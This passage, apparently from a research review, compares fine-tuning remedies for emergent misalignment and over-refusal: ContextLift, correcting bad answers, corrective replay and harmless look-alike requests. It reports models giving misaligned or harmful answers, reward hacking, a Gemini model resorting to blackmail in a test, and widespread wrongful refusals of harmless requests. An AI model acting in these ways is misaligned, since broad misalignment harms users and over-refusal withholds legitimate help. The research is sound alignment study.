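Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. Using their rule, they found 358 different situations in the security set, 632 in the legal set and 783 in the medical set. Every defence they compared added 1,080 examples with good answers, one after every five bad ones. Generic mixing used 1,080 different examples, while ContextLift used half generic examples and half copies of those examples with borrowed situations.

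They then put a one-sentence cue before each standard question. In the security test, for instance, the user mentions changing the company's administrator passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck. In the matching everyday prompt, the user is reorganising recipe cards and labelling spice jars.

The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned after a cue from the harmful domain, over three training runs. The middle rows are controls.

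| Examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 generic examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 generic examples, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540 generic examples, plus copies with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 540 generic examples, plus copies with situations from the bad-advice set (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

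In every domain, the worst ContextLift run was better than the best run with generic mixing. Without a cue, the two methods were almost equal (1.2% to 6.0% for ContextLift and 1.9% to 5.6% for generic mixing), so the usual test would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Models trained with either method still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time when asked for advice in the fine-tuning domain. ContextLift therefore stopped most of the spillover without stopping the behaviour that the fine-tuning set taught directly.

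The everyday cue tests how much of the effect comes from adding any sentence at all. After generic mixing, misaligned answers with this cue made up 1.1% of responses in the security test, 1.7% in the legal test and 11.7% in the medical test, where the rate without a cue was 5.6%. Adding a sentence therefore explains little of the security and legal results, but it may explain a small part of the medical result.

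### Why everyday situations also help

Using the generic examples twice had no effect, so the copies with an added sentence helped because of that sentence. It also helped when it described a situation from outside the harmful domain. Everyday situations from ordinary chat closed 83% of the gap between plain duplicates and ContextLift for security, 73% for legal advice and 79% for medical advice. Situations from the harmful domain then removed 57%, 60% and 43% of the remaining misalignment, respectively.

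This result doesn't entirely fit the explanation that led to the method. Mai and Kaczér argue that added examples can remove the shortcut only if they combine the domain's situations with good answers. Copies with everyday situations lack that combination, yet they produced most of the benefit.

The copies may also teach models more generally to answer the question and treat the sentence beside it as background. Models trained on bad advice alone often failed to do this. About 40% of their answers to cued questions were incoherent, mostly because they responded to the cue instead of the question. The misalignment rate excludes these answers, which inflates the figures in the table's first row. Any irrelevant sentence could teach a model to focus on the question, which would make it less likely to give its bad advice.

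The failures that remained under ContextLift support this interpretation. Mai and Kaczér read all 471 and found that more than 90% were answers to three questions that leave the subject open, such as "hey I feel bored". In 74% to 90% of the failures, depending on the domain, the model had responded to the cue. For example, a user who mentions persistent stomach pain and then complains of boredom may well get bad advice about the stomach.

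Such an answer is closer to the trained behaviour than to broad misalignment. To separate the two, the researchers had the judge model sort the prompts by whether they could be read as requests for domain advice. On prompts that clearly could not, the rate of misaligned answers under ContextLift was 2.5% for security, 3.3% for legal advice and 10.6% for medical advice. On the rest, it was 3.7%, 20.6% and 25.8%. With generic mixing, the rates on the clearly unrelated prompts were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%, so ambiguous prompts don't account for most of the original problem.

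Everyday situations probably also accounted for much of the improvement in a more realistic test. The researchers hid 600 examples of bad advice among 5,400 ordinary conversations and drew the situations for 600 copies from the whole set. Only 31 to 77 of those copies used a situation from a bad example. Even so, misalignment after a domain cue fell from 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% with generic mixing to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1% with ContextLift.

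The method also worked on the fish recipes. Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned answers 17.8% of the time after a cue about the sea and 25.3% of the time after one about cooking. The safe recipes therefore did not prevent misaligned answers even in conversations about cooking, though some of these answers may have been more suggestions of poisoned food. Mixing in generic examples reduced the two rates to 1.8% and 10.0%. ContextLift reduced them to 1.7% and 2.9%, so its improvement over generic mixing was almost entirely in the cooking context.

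### The cell that ContextLift fills

For bad security advice, the correlated properties are the subject of the prompt and the quality of the answer.

| Context | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The fine-tuning set | ContextLift's copies |
| Anything else | Empty | Generic examples |

Generic mixing adds only good answers on other subjects, however many examples the developer uses. ContextLift also adds good answers on the same subject as the bad ones. The developer can leave out bad answers on other subjects, since nobody wants the model to give them.

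Each copy differs from its original only in the situation and keeps the same answer, which teaches the model that the situation doesn't matter. This resembles the caption edits that kept the meaning. The copy also shares its situation with a harmful training prompt but has a different request and a good answer, so it works as a near miss for that prompt.

The copies make up only about 8% of the training set. In the linear model, a share that small would be enough only if the features had no noise. This is nearly true here, because the request identifies the bad advice almost perfectly.

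The near misses are rather distant, though. A question about Elsa's Instagram account is very different from a request for security advice, and the training data don't show how the model should answer the many questions that fall between the two, such as a harmless factual question about who invented the computer password. A good answer to that question would be a closer near miss, but a developer would have to know the domain to write it.

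### How far the result extends

Mai and Kaczér tested one 7-billion-parameter model with one judge and one mixing rate. The test cues were new sentences, but they came from the same domains as the borrowed situations, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the legal and medical cues from the training prompts. The results therefore provide little evidence about cues further from the training data, such as the request for a beginner's explanation that worked on DeepSeek-V3.1.

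The method also needs situations it can take from the training data. Some datasets contain none, including a set of contract clauses used to check for side effects. For these datasets the copies are plain duplicates, which gave no protection in the main experiment. The method also can't cover a trigger in the system prompt or the answer's format unless that trigger appears in the training prompts. The coding prompt would have been the obvious test, but training on insecure code barely misaligns this model, so the method had little to correct.

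ContextLift seems safe to use on harmless data. On four ordinary tasks, including questions in Faroese and algebra with redefined symbols, models trained with it scored at most 1.3 points below models trained without added examples.

Other studies also favour targeted examples over generic ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used clean answers under ordinary prompts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model carries good behaviour into a context where it is harmful.

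None of the ContextLift experiments measured the model's representations, so they do not show whether the model represents "security" and "give bad advice" more separately than before.

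## Fine-tuning experiments that correct the answer to the same question

ContextLift leaves the bad advice in the training set and adds good answers. A developer who knows which answers are bad can instead delete or correct them. Epifano compared deletion and correction on the same examples.

### Correction against deletion

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations. One version of the training set left out a randomly chosen subset of the bad examples. Another kept the questions from that same subset but replaced the answers with corrected ones written by a different language model. The number of training steps stayed the same. The table shows the share of coherent answers to 56 open-ended questions that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

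| Share of the bad answers treated | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting half of them hardly reduced it. Correction also improved the models' medical advice. On 200 medical questions kept out of training, a judge scored answers 12.9 points higher (out of 100) after correcting a quarter of the bad answers than after deleting them. Scores on multiple-choice medical tests stayed within a point of the original model's, even for models whose advice the judge rated more than 50 points worse.

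Deletion probably does so little because a small amount of bad advice is enough to cause misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and found that a random 5% of them caused about as much misalignment as the full set. Deletion works when it removes nearly all the bad advice. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of bad financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random half of the mixture reduced that to 13.9%, while removing 97% of the bad advice reduced it to zero.

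Epifano also put deletion at a disadvantage by training for a fixed number of steps, because a model with a smaller training set goes through the remaining bad answers more often. After half the bad answers were deleted, the rest made up a third of the training examples, compared with a quarter when half were corrected. This can't explain the whole gap, because correcting a quarter of the bad answers led to less misalignment than deleting half of them, even though it left a larger share of bad advice (37.5%).

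If some of the medical answers are deleted, all the remaining ones are still bad, so the subject predicts bad advice as well as it did before. Correcting a quarter of them instead weakens this correlation, because only 75% of the medical answers are then bad.

Epifano found the same ordering in two other settings. Misalignment was 5.1 percentage points lower after correction than after deletion in Gemma-4-12B, and 14.9 points lower in Qwen trained on bad financial advice. Another experiment used 605 examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of them left the model's hacking score at about 63 out of 100, but replacing them with honest solutions to the same tasks lowered it by 21 points. These models never became broadly misaligned, so that result applies only to the reward hacking they were trained on.

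### Whether the question has to be the same

If a correction works as a near miss, a good answer to the same question should help more than a good answer to a different one. To test this, Epifano replaced the same quarter of the bad answers with other examples. The unrelated questions in the table came from websites about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets.

| Replacement for the 1,712 bad examples | Misaligned answers |
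|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% |
| Unrelated questions, answered by people | 26.3% |
| New medical questions, answered correctly by a model | 23.1% |
| Unrelated questions, with the answers rewritten by a model | 21.8% |
| The same questions, with corrected answers | 19.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers to new medical questions gave about half the benefit of fine-tuning on corrected answers to the same questions. Model-written answers about bicycles and pets did at least as well, so part of the benefit requires neither the same question nor the same subject.

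The human answers had no measurable effect, even though the askers had accepted them and most were presumably sound. Something about the model's writing may therefore have contributed, though one of Epifano's three judges didn't find a significant difference between the human and rewritten answers. Telling the model to write as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant had no measurable additional effect.

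Rewriting answers in the model's style doesn't seem to reduce misalignment unless the content is also corrected. In a separate test, the same model reworded 10% of the bad answers but kept the bad advice. Misalignment was 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for the untreated set. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.0 to +3.3 points, so it excludes a reduction as large as the 3.7 points from correcting the same examples. Correct answers supplied with the original dataset worked about as well as the new corrections (25.1% misalignment against 24.8%).

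### What three training runs can resolve

Each training run depends on a random seed, which sets the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data. Epifano used the same three seeds for every treatment and compared runs with matching seeds. If the three differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

d ± 4.30 s/√3, or about d ± 2.5 s.

With six runs it would be about d ± 1.05 s, less than half as wide for the same spread.

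Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered misalignment by 1.7 points, with an interval from a 5.4-point reduction to a 2.0-point increase, so the runs don't rule out a benefit from deletion. Six runs with the same spread would have narrowed the interval to reductions between about 0.1 and 3.3 points. Correction lowered misalignment by 7.3 points more than deletion did, with an interval from 1.5 to 13.2, so it is fairly clear that correction works better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

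The comparison with new medical questions is less conclusive. In the first three runs, corrections to the original questions did better by 3.7 points, with a p-value of 0.010. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. Epifano then trained three more models for each treatment. The gap grew to 6.6 points, but the p-value rose to 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. These p-values imply that the gap varied about six times as much between runs in the second set as in the first.

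The second set is therefore too noisy to confirm the first result, but doesn't contradict it. The average over all six runs, 5.1 points, suggests that the shared question helps, though Epifano hadn't planned a test on the combined runs. The reward-hacking experiment is evidence against this, because honest solutions to different tasks lowered the hacking score by about as much as honest solutions to the same tasks.

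### One answer per question

A bad answer and its correction are close to a minimal pair, but no single run contains both. Epifano also randomly chose which answers to correct, so nothing in a question indicates whether a good or bad answer follows, as in the earlier mixtures of good and bad answers from one domain. Corrections can therefore only make bad advice less frequent.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every answer in the training set more probable, so if a question appeared once with each of two answers, the model would learn to give each about half the time. To create a useful contrast, the training also has to indicate which answer is better, as preference training does.

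### Repair after training

A model can learn from both answers if the correction comes later. Epifano trained the models from the untreated mixture for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. When the examples are corrections, this procedure is called corrective replay.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary conversations | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% |
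| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% |

The model in the last row was trained on a bad answer and then on a good answer to the same question. This is the closest Epifano's experiments come to giving one model both halves of a minimal pair. This training made no measurable difference, with an interval of −1.5 to +1.3 points for the gap between the last two rows.

Epifano suggests that the correct medical answers worked better than the chat conversations because the misaligned model predicted the medical answers badly, which left training more to change. The model's loss on those answers was more than twice its loss on the conversations. This explanation doesn't require the model to compare two answers to the same question.

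Earlier work also found that the data used to repair a model need not match the data that misaligned it. For example, training on correct health advice nearly realigned a model that had been trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that good examples from the original domain reverse more of the harmful training, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its broad effects.

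Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and misaligned a model on each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task. But training on good examples from most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which task had caused it. The repair is therefore unlikely to depend on a precise contrast with the bad examples.

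Differences in answer length complicate the evidence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. The abstract says rapid realignment largely disappeared with this control, but the experiments mainly show that the repaired model lost its resistance to further bad training. Epifano chose conversations whose answers were about as long as the corrections, so length probably doesn't explain the difference between those two repairs.

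Repair can also be incomplete or make a model less useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested methods for realigning models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. Most methods had limited success with Gemma 2, and one repair of Llama 3.1 lowered its average score for general usefulness from 77.5 to 55.8. Epifano's repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the original model. The gap was 10.5 points after training on corrected answers to the original questions.

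Individual behaviours may also have changed substantially despite the low misalignment rate of 2.4%, as Domingues and colleagues found with other low rates. Epifano didn't check whether the repair would survive further training or test it on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues had found misalignment on such prompts after similar repairs.

### Swapped answers and preference labels

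Other researchers have found that replacing answers can work where deleting examples fails. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes preliminary experiments with a Gemini model fine-tuned on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from other models, the doubts about the date went away. Dropping the prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 5% of prompts whose answers involved role-play. But the replacement answers could differ from the originals in many ways, so the experiment doesn't identify which difference mattered.

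Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a more controlled change. Preference training had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In many of the training examples that seemed most responsible for this behavior, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Goodfire ranked the 378,000 examples by how much they seemed to contribute to harmful responses and selected the top 30,000. Deleting these reduced harmful responses by 63%, while swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Swapping keeps both answers and changes only which one the training favours, so it tests the value of a contrast more directly than Epifano's corrections do. However, Epifano notes that swapping beat deletion only at the largest of the three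 sizes tested. Deleting all the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced harmful responses by 84%, more than swapping did.

Editing training examples can also fail to remove a habit. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible usually worked no better than deleting random ones, except for refusals. They also removed every bold marker from the training examples, but the model still used bold just as often. They suspect that the model had learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. If so, correcting the fine-tuning examples would not remove those habits.

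### Choosing which examples to correct

Epifano's main experiment corrected a random selection of the bad answers, but a developer with a limited budget would want to correct the most harmful ones. Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. The standard approach, an influence function, estimates the effect of giving example z slightly more weight in training:

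influence of z = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here φ is a score for the behaviour, ∇φ describes how that score changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on z changes with each weight. The matrix H describes how the slope of the training loss changes with the weights. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) estimates how extra emphasis on z would move the weights, and multiplying it by ∇φ estimates how that movement would change the score.

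Such estimates can distinguish between examples that are all bad. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment on career advice, 45% of answers were misaligned after training on the full set. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The rankings worked less well on other models, so a developer can't reliably compute them once and reuse them.

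In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the behaviour score with the position of the model's representation along a direction such as "evil". They also tested a shortcut that only measures how far each training example lies along that direction. The shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function, and often worked about as well.

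The shortcut depends on a direction that tracks the right concept. Epifano built a "reckless advisor" direction that changed how reckless a model's advice was. But it separated bad medical advice from ordinary chat only slightly better than chance, because it mostly tracked confident, concrete instructions, which are correlated with recklessness.

Epifano's influence estimates also failed a test on new data. Epifano deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained the model and measured how much less likely it became to give a fixed set of misaligned answers. The estimates had a rank correlation with the results of 0.87 on the ten groups used to develop the method, but −0.05 on 20 new random groups. Random groups contain similar amounts of bad advice, which makes their effects hard to rank. But the estimates were also less useful than a language model judge for choosing which examples to correct.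 Correcting the 685 examples they ranked highest left misalignment at 25.1%, compared with 22.3% for the 685 that the judge rated most harmful. Computing the estimates took about 12 hours on a high-end processor, while the judge cost a few dollars.

Correcting the quarter of the bad medical answers that the judge rated worst reduced misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. On financial advice, the judge's selection had no measurable advantage. Attribution is also limited as a way to choose which answers to correct, because it estimates the effect of downweighting or removing an example. Epifano's results show that correcting an example can help a lot even when deleting it would help little.

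## Refusal training with harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

A language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help killing a person, may also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Researchers call refusing harmless requests like this one over-refusal. The correlated concepts are dangerous wording and dangerous intent, which usually occur together in the data developers use to teach refusal.

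In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's early open model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples made the model much less harmful, but with 2,000 it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

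### Tests built from look-alikes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, with 25 questions in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "coke", and another applies violent verbs to harmless targets, such as a Python process. Minimal edits turn these into 200 clearly unsafe contrasts, for instance by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". In four of the types, each unsafe question is the contrast for two safe ones. The unsafe questions help identify models that simply answer everything. One 2023 model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

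Later tests are much larger because language models write the prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists PHTest, with about 3,260 harmless look-alikes, and OR-Bench, with 80,000, and introduces its own collection of 16,000. For this collection, one model wrote each prompt and another judged whether it was really unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several models refused it and a final check found it harmless.

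Measured over-refusal rates for current models depend heavily on the test. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half of FalseReject's 1,100 test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Some of the shortfall came from cautious partial answers. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fully answered 56% of the prompts, partly answered about 18% and refused about a quarter. The results also overstate how often models over-refuse in ordinary use, because a prompt was included only if at least one model failed on it.

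Models now rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal tests nearly saturated, so they can measure little further improvement. Models still refuse harmless requests in harder tests. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same sensitive keywords, and reports refusal rates of about 18% to 20% on the harmless ones. Models that process speech refused more often in *AOR-Bench* (2026), where Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless look-alikes and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

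### A boundary inside one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested training on matched requests most directly. They wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about the same political topics, as a civics tutor might have to.

The starting model, Qwen3-8B, refused 9.5% of harmful political requests and 2% of XSTest's safe questions. After training only on refusals, about 40,000 of them, it refused 84.8% of the harmful political requests but also 74% of the safe questions. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, as expected for a model that refuses so many requests.

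An automatic generator turned each harmful training prompt into a pair of requests on the same narrow subject, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and its harmful counterpart asks for text that condemns the agency's enforcement as malicious. The researchers added 4,986 such harmless requests to a training set with 32,405 refusals. On the harmless requests, training penalised the model for departing from its original predictions. The table gives refusal rates on 1,539 pairs that the same generator made from a separate set of prompts.

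| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless counterparts | 32.9% | 91.9% |
| With the harmless counterparts | 4.2% | 87.7% |

For every 1,000 pairs, the model refused 288 fewer harmless requests and 42 fewer harmful ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, the change would be worthwhile as long as one harmful answer did less damage than about seven wrongful refusals.

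Both rates would also fall if the model simply became more willing to answer. A measure from signal detection theory separates that from a better ability to tell the requests apart:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A general shift towards answering lowers both terms equally and leaves d′ unchanged. Without the harmless counterparts, d′ is 1.40 − (−0.44) = 1.84. With them, it is 1.16 − (−1.73) = 2.89. So the model did become better at distinguishing the requests, at least if its tendency to refuse varies in roughly the way the formula assumes.

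It isn't clear how the model distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In the pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is an instruction, so the model could have learned grammatical form as well as intent. Bianchi and colleagues found that form matters in refusal training, as their models complied with harmful instructions more often when the safety examples were questions. Test pairs from the same generator can't rule out that the model relied on form.

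The gains were also mostly limited to prompts like those in the training data. In a later comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless counterparts with checked answers to the training data for Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek model. Wrongful refusals on the political pairs fell by 48 and 53 percentage points, and refusals of the harmful requests fell by 3 and 4 points. Refusals on the XSTest benchmark hardly changed.

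Broader data had more effect on XSTest. When the researchers added ordinary harmless requests to the training data, Qwen refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe questions if another model had written the answers to those requests, but 5.2% if Qwen had written them and they had passed a check. Adding 11,955 harmless look-alikes of 18 types to the refusal examples also reduced wrongful refusals. But many of those types, such as words with two meanings and questions about fictional characters, are also in XSTest, so this result doesn't show that the training helps with unfamiliar types. After this training, the model gave fewer unsafe answers according to the paper's text, but more according to a figure caption.

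### Harmless rewrites of harmful training requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusal training teaches a model to associate refusal with everything in a harmful request, including innocent phrases such as "Can you help me create a video". The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten requests.

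A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the rewrites before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on only the harmful requests and refusals. Even when the rewrites could drop any details of the original, the fine-tuned model refused 96% of them.

The next table compares two sets of harmless examples that the researchers mixed with the harmful requests. One contained about 22,000 general instructions and the other 248 rewrites. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

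| Training | Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | Hard OR-Bench look-alikes refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful SorryBench requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and general instructions | 96% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and rewrites | 56% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The rewrites helped on look-alikes from other collections, although the model still refused more than half of them. However, the baseline model, trained on 22,000 general instructions, refused nearly every school maths problem. This is strange, because Bianchi and colleagues' models kept answering ordinary instructions after training on a similar number. The training recipe evidently made models prone to refusal, which may exaggerate the advantage of the rewrites.

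The rewrites also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The share it did not refuse rose modestly, from 1.4% to 8.0%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, that share was 8.2% with general instructions and 25.3% with rewrites. They detected refusals by keywords, so these figures may include some evasive but harmless answers.

Closer near misses led to less over-refusal. The model refused 21.1% of ordinary conversation prompts with the original rewrites, 54.6% with rewrites that could drop one detail of the harmful request, and 60.3% with rewrites that could drop any number of details. But the looser rewrites lowered the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse, to 3.5% and 4.2%, so how closely to match the requests depends partly on which kind of mistake is more acceptable.

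Even the close rewrites can differ from the originals in more than intent. The filing-cabinet example removes the theft but also adds reassuring words, so a model could learn to rely on those words instead of the intent. Similarly, a classifier trained on incomplete edits learns only the features that the edits change.

Developers also use matched requests to train separate filters that screen prompts before a model receives them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware, describes training data in which each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent or framing. The smaller of its two filters wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones across seven tests. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the harmless counterparts contribute. Many of the counterparts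 use educational, journalistic or clinical framings, and a filter could learn to treat the framing itself as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

### Look-alikes without harmful twins

A training set can also supply the missing harmless look-alikes without matching each one to a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject. The table compares these models' outright refusals with those of models trained on general examples alone.

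| Model | FalseReject, without look-alikes | FalseReject, with look-alikes | Hard OR-Bench, without look-alikes | Hard OR-Bench, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.6% | 1.2% | 55.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.5% | 0.8% | 46.7% | 22.5% |

The training almost eliminated refusals on new prompts from the same generator but removed only about a third to a half of refusals on OR-Bench. Most of the benefit therefore depended on something specific to FalseReject's prompts.

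Safety scores didn't fall. On harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, for example, Llama's score rose from 94.7% to 95.6%. But the scoring counts a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that gave every sensitive request a safe partial answer would score 100% on both without telling them apart. The training answers encourage this style, because each one discusses a safe and an unsafe reading of the request. That may be a good way to handle an ambiguous request, but it makes high scores weak evidence that the model separates wording from intent.

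In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used look-alikes in a contrastive loss, which they applied before ordinary refusal training. They used XSTest's 250 safe questions and 500 harmful prompts from an unrelated collection, treating the two kinds of prompt as non-matching examples. They applied the loss at a middle layer and froze all later layers during this stage. Refusal training then used 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 other harmful prompts. For comparison, they trained models with the XSTest questions simply included in the fine-tuning data.

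| Model and use of the look-alikes | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 41% | 15% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B, in fine-tuning | 41% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, in the contrastive stage | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, in fine-tuning | 47% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, in the contrastive stage | 29% | 9% | 6% |

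The contrastive stage reduced refusals on all four over-refusal tests that were absent from training, in all three models tested. The models lost little or no safety, and the smallest became safer. Using the look-alikes in ordinary fine-tuning helped much less, though the contrastive stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts. The contrastive stage reduced general ability somewhat, with Llama's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

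The two kinds of prompt came from different sources, so the loss could also have trained the model to distinguish short, hand-written questions from the other collection's style of prompt. Results on other researchers' tests suggest the model learned more than this difference in style, but those tests contain many of the same kinds of look-alike as XSTest. A stricter test would train on nine of XSTest's ten types and measure refusals on the tenth.

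Filtering can also remove the most informative look-alikes. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains on harmless requests whose format resembles an attack, but keeps a request only if the model answers it at least once in four attempts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this discards 9% of the requests, the ones the model refuses most consistently.

Changing the training answers may reduce over-refusal even without near-miss examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that statements of refusal in the training answers lead models to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced wrongful refusals and kept safety comparable. By contrast, every fix applied after training in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) increased compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts, although the increase on unsafe prompts was only moderate in Llama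 3.1 8B.

### Distances inside the model

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why refusal spreads even when the training set includes look-alikes with helpful answers. For a look-alike x, let

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

A higher m means a stronger preference for refusing. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients of the training loss for refusing x and for answering it, and let g_harm be the average gradient for refusing harmful requests. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests changes m by approximately

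η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm.

In Llama 2 7B, the gradient for refusing harmful requests was more similar to the gradient for refusing harmless look-alikes than to the gradient for answering them, so learning to refuse harmful requests also pushed the model towards refusing look-alikes. The gradients for different harmful requests were also very similar to one another, so their effects could add up. The researchers' method removes the main directions of the harmful gradients from the updates for look-alikes and adds a contrastive loss. Compared with the next-best method, it improved results on over-refusal by up to 14% in relative terms and on safety by up to 1.2%.

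Lu and colleagues also used a related measure of similarity between prompts, based on how strongly a training step on one prompt would change the model's scores for the first word of its answer to another. They compared 25 harmful prompts with 25 look-alikes before and after training. The similarity between the two groups was high and stayed roughly constant during ordinary refusal training, so the model learned to refuse without learning to separate the groups by this measure. The contrastive stage reduced the similarity substantially, but the reduction may be smaller for new prompts because both groups came from XSTest, which also supplied the look-alikes for that stage.

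Measurements of the representations are harder to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of Llama 2's representations, harmful requests and look-alikes are distinguishable at layer 13 but overlap more in later layers, though such plots can hide a separation in other dimensions. Xue and colleagues found that the harmless requests their trained model refused were closer to the rewrites than the ones it answered were. This links the representation to the behaviour, but doesn't show whether training on the rewrites moved the two kinds of request apart.

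*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction associated with wrongful refusal differs from the direction for refusing harmful requests and varies between layers. The paper also warns that harmful and harmless requests from different datasets may be easy to separate in early layers only because their wording differs. Matched requests would reduce this problem. Researchers could use López-Ávila and colleagues' 1,539 test pairs to compare representations before and after training if they first gave both requests in each pair the same grammatical form.

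## Measurements of overlap inside the model

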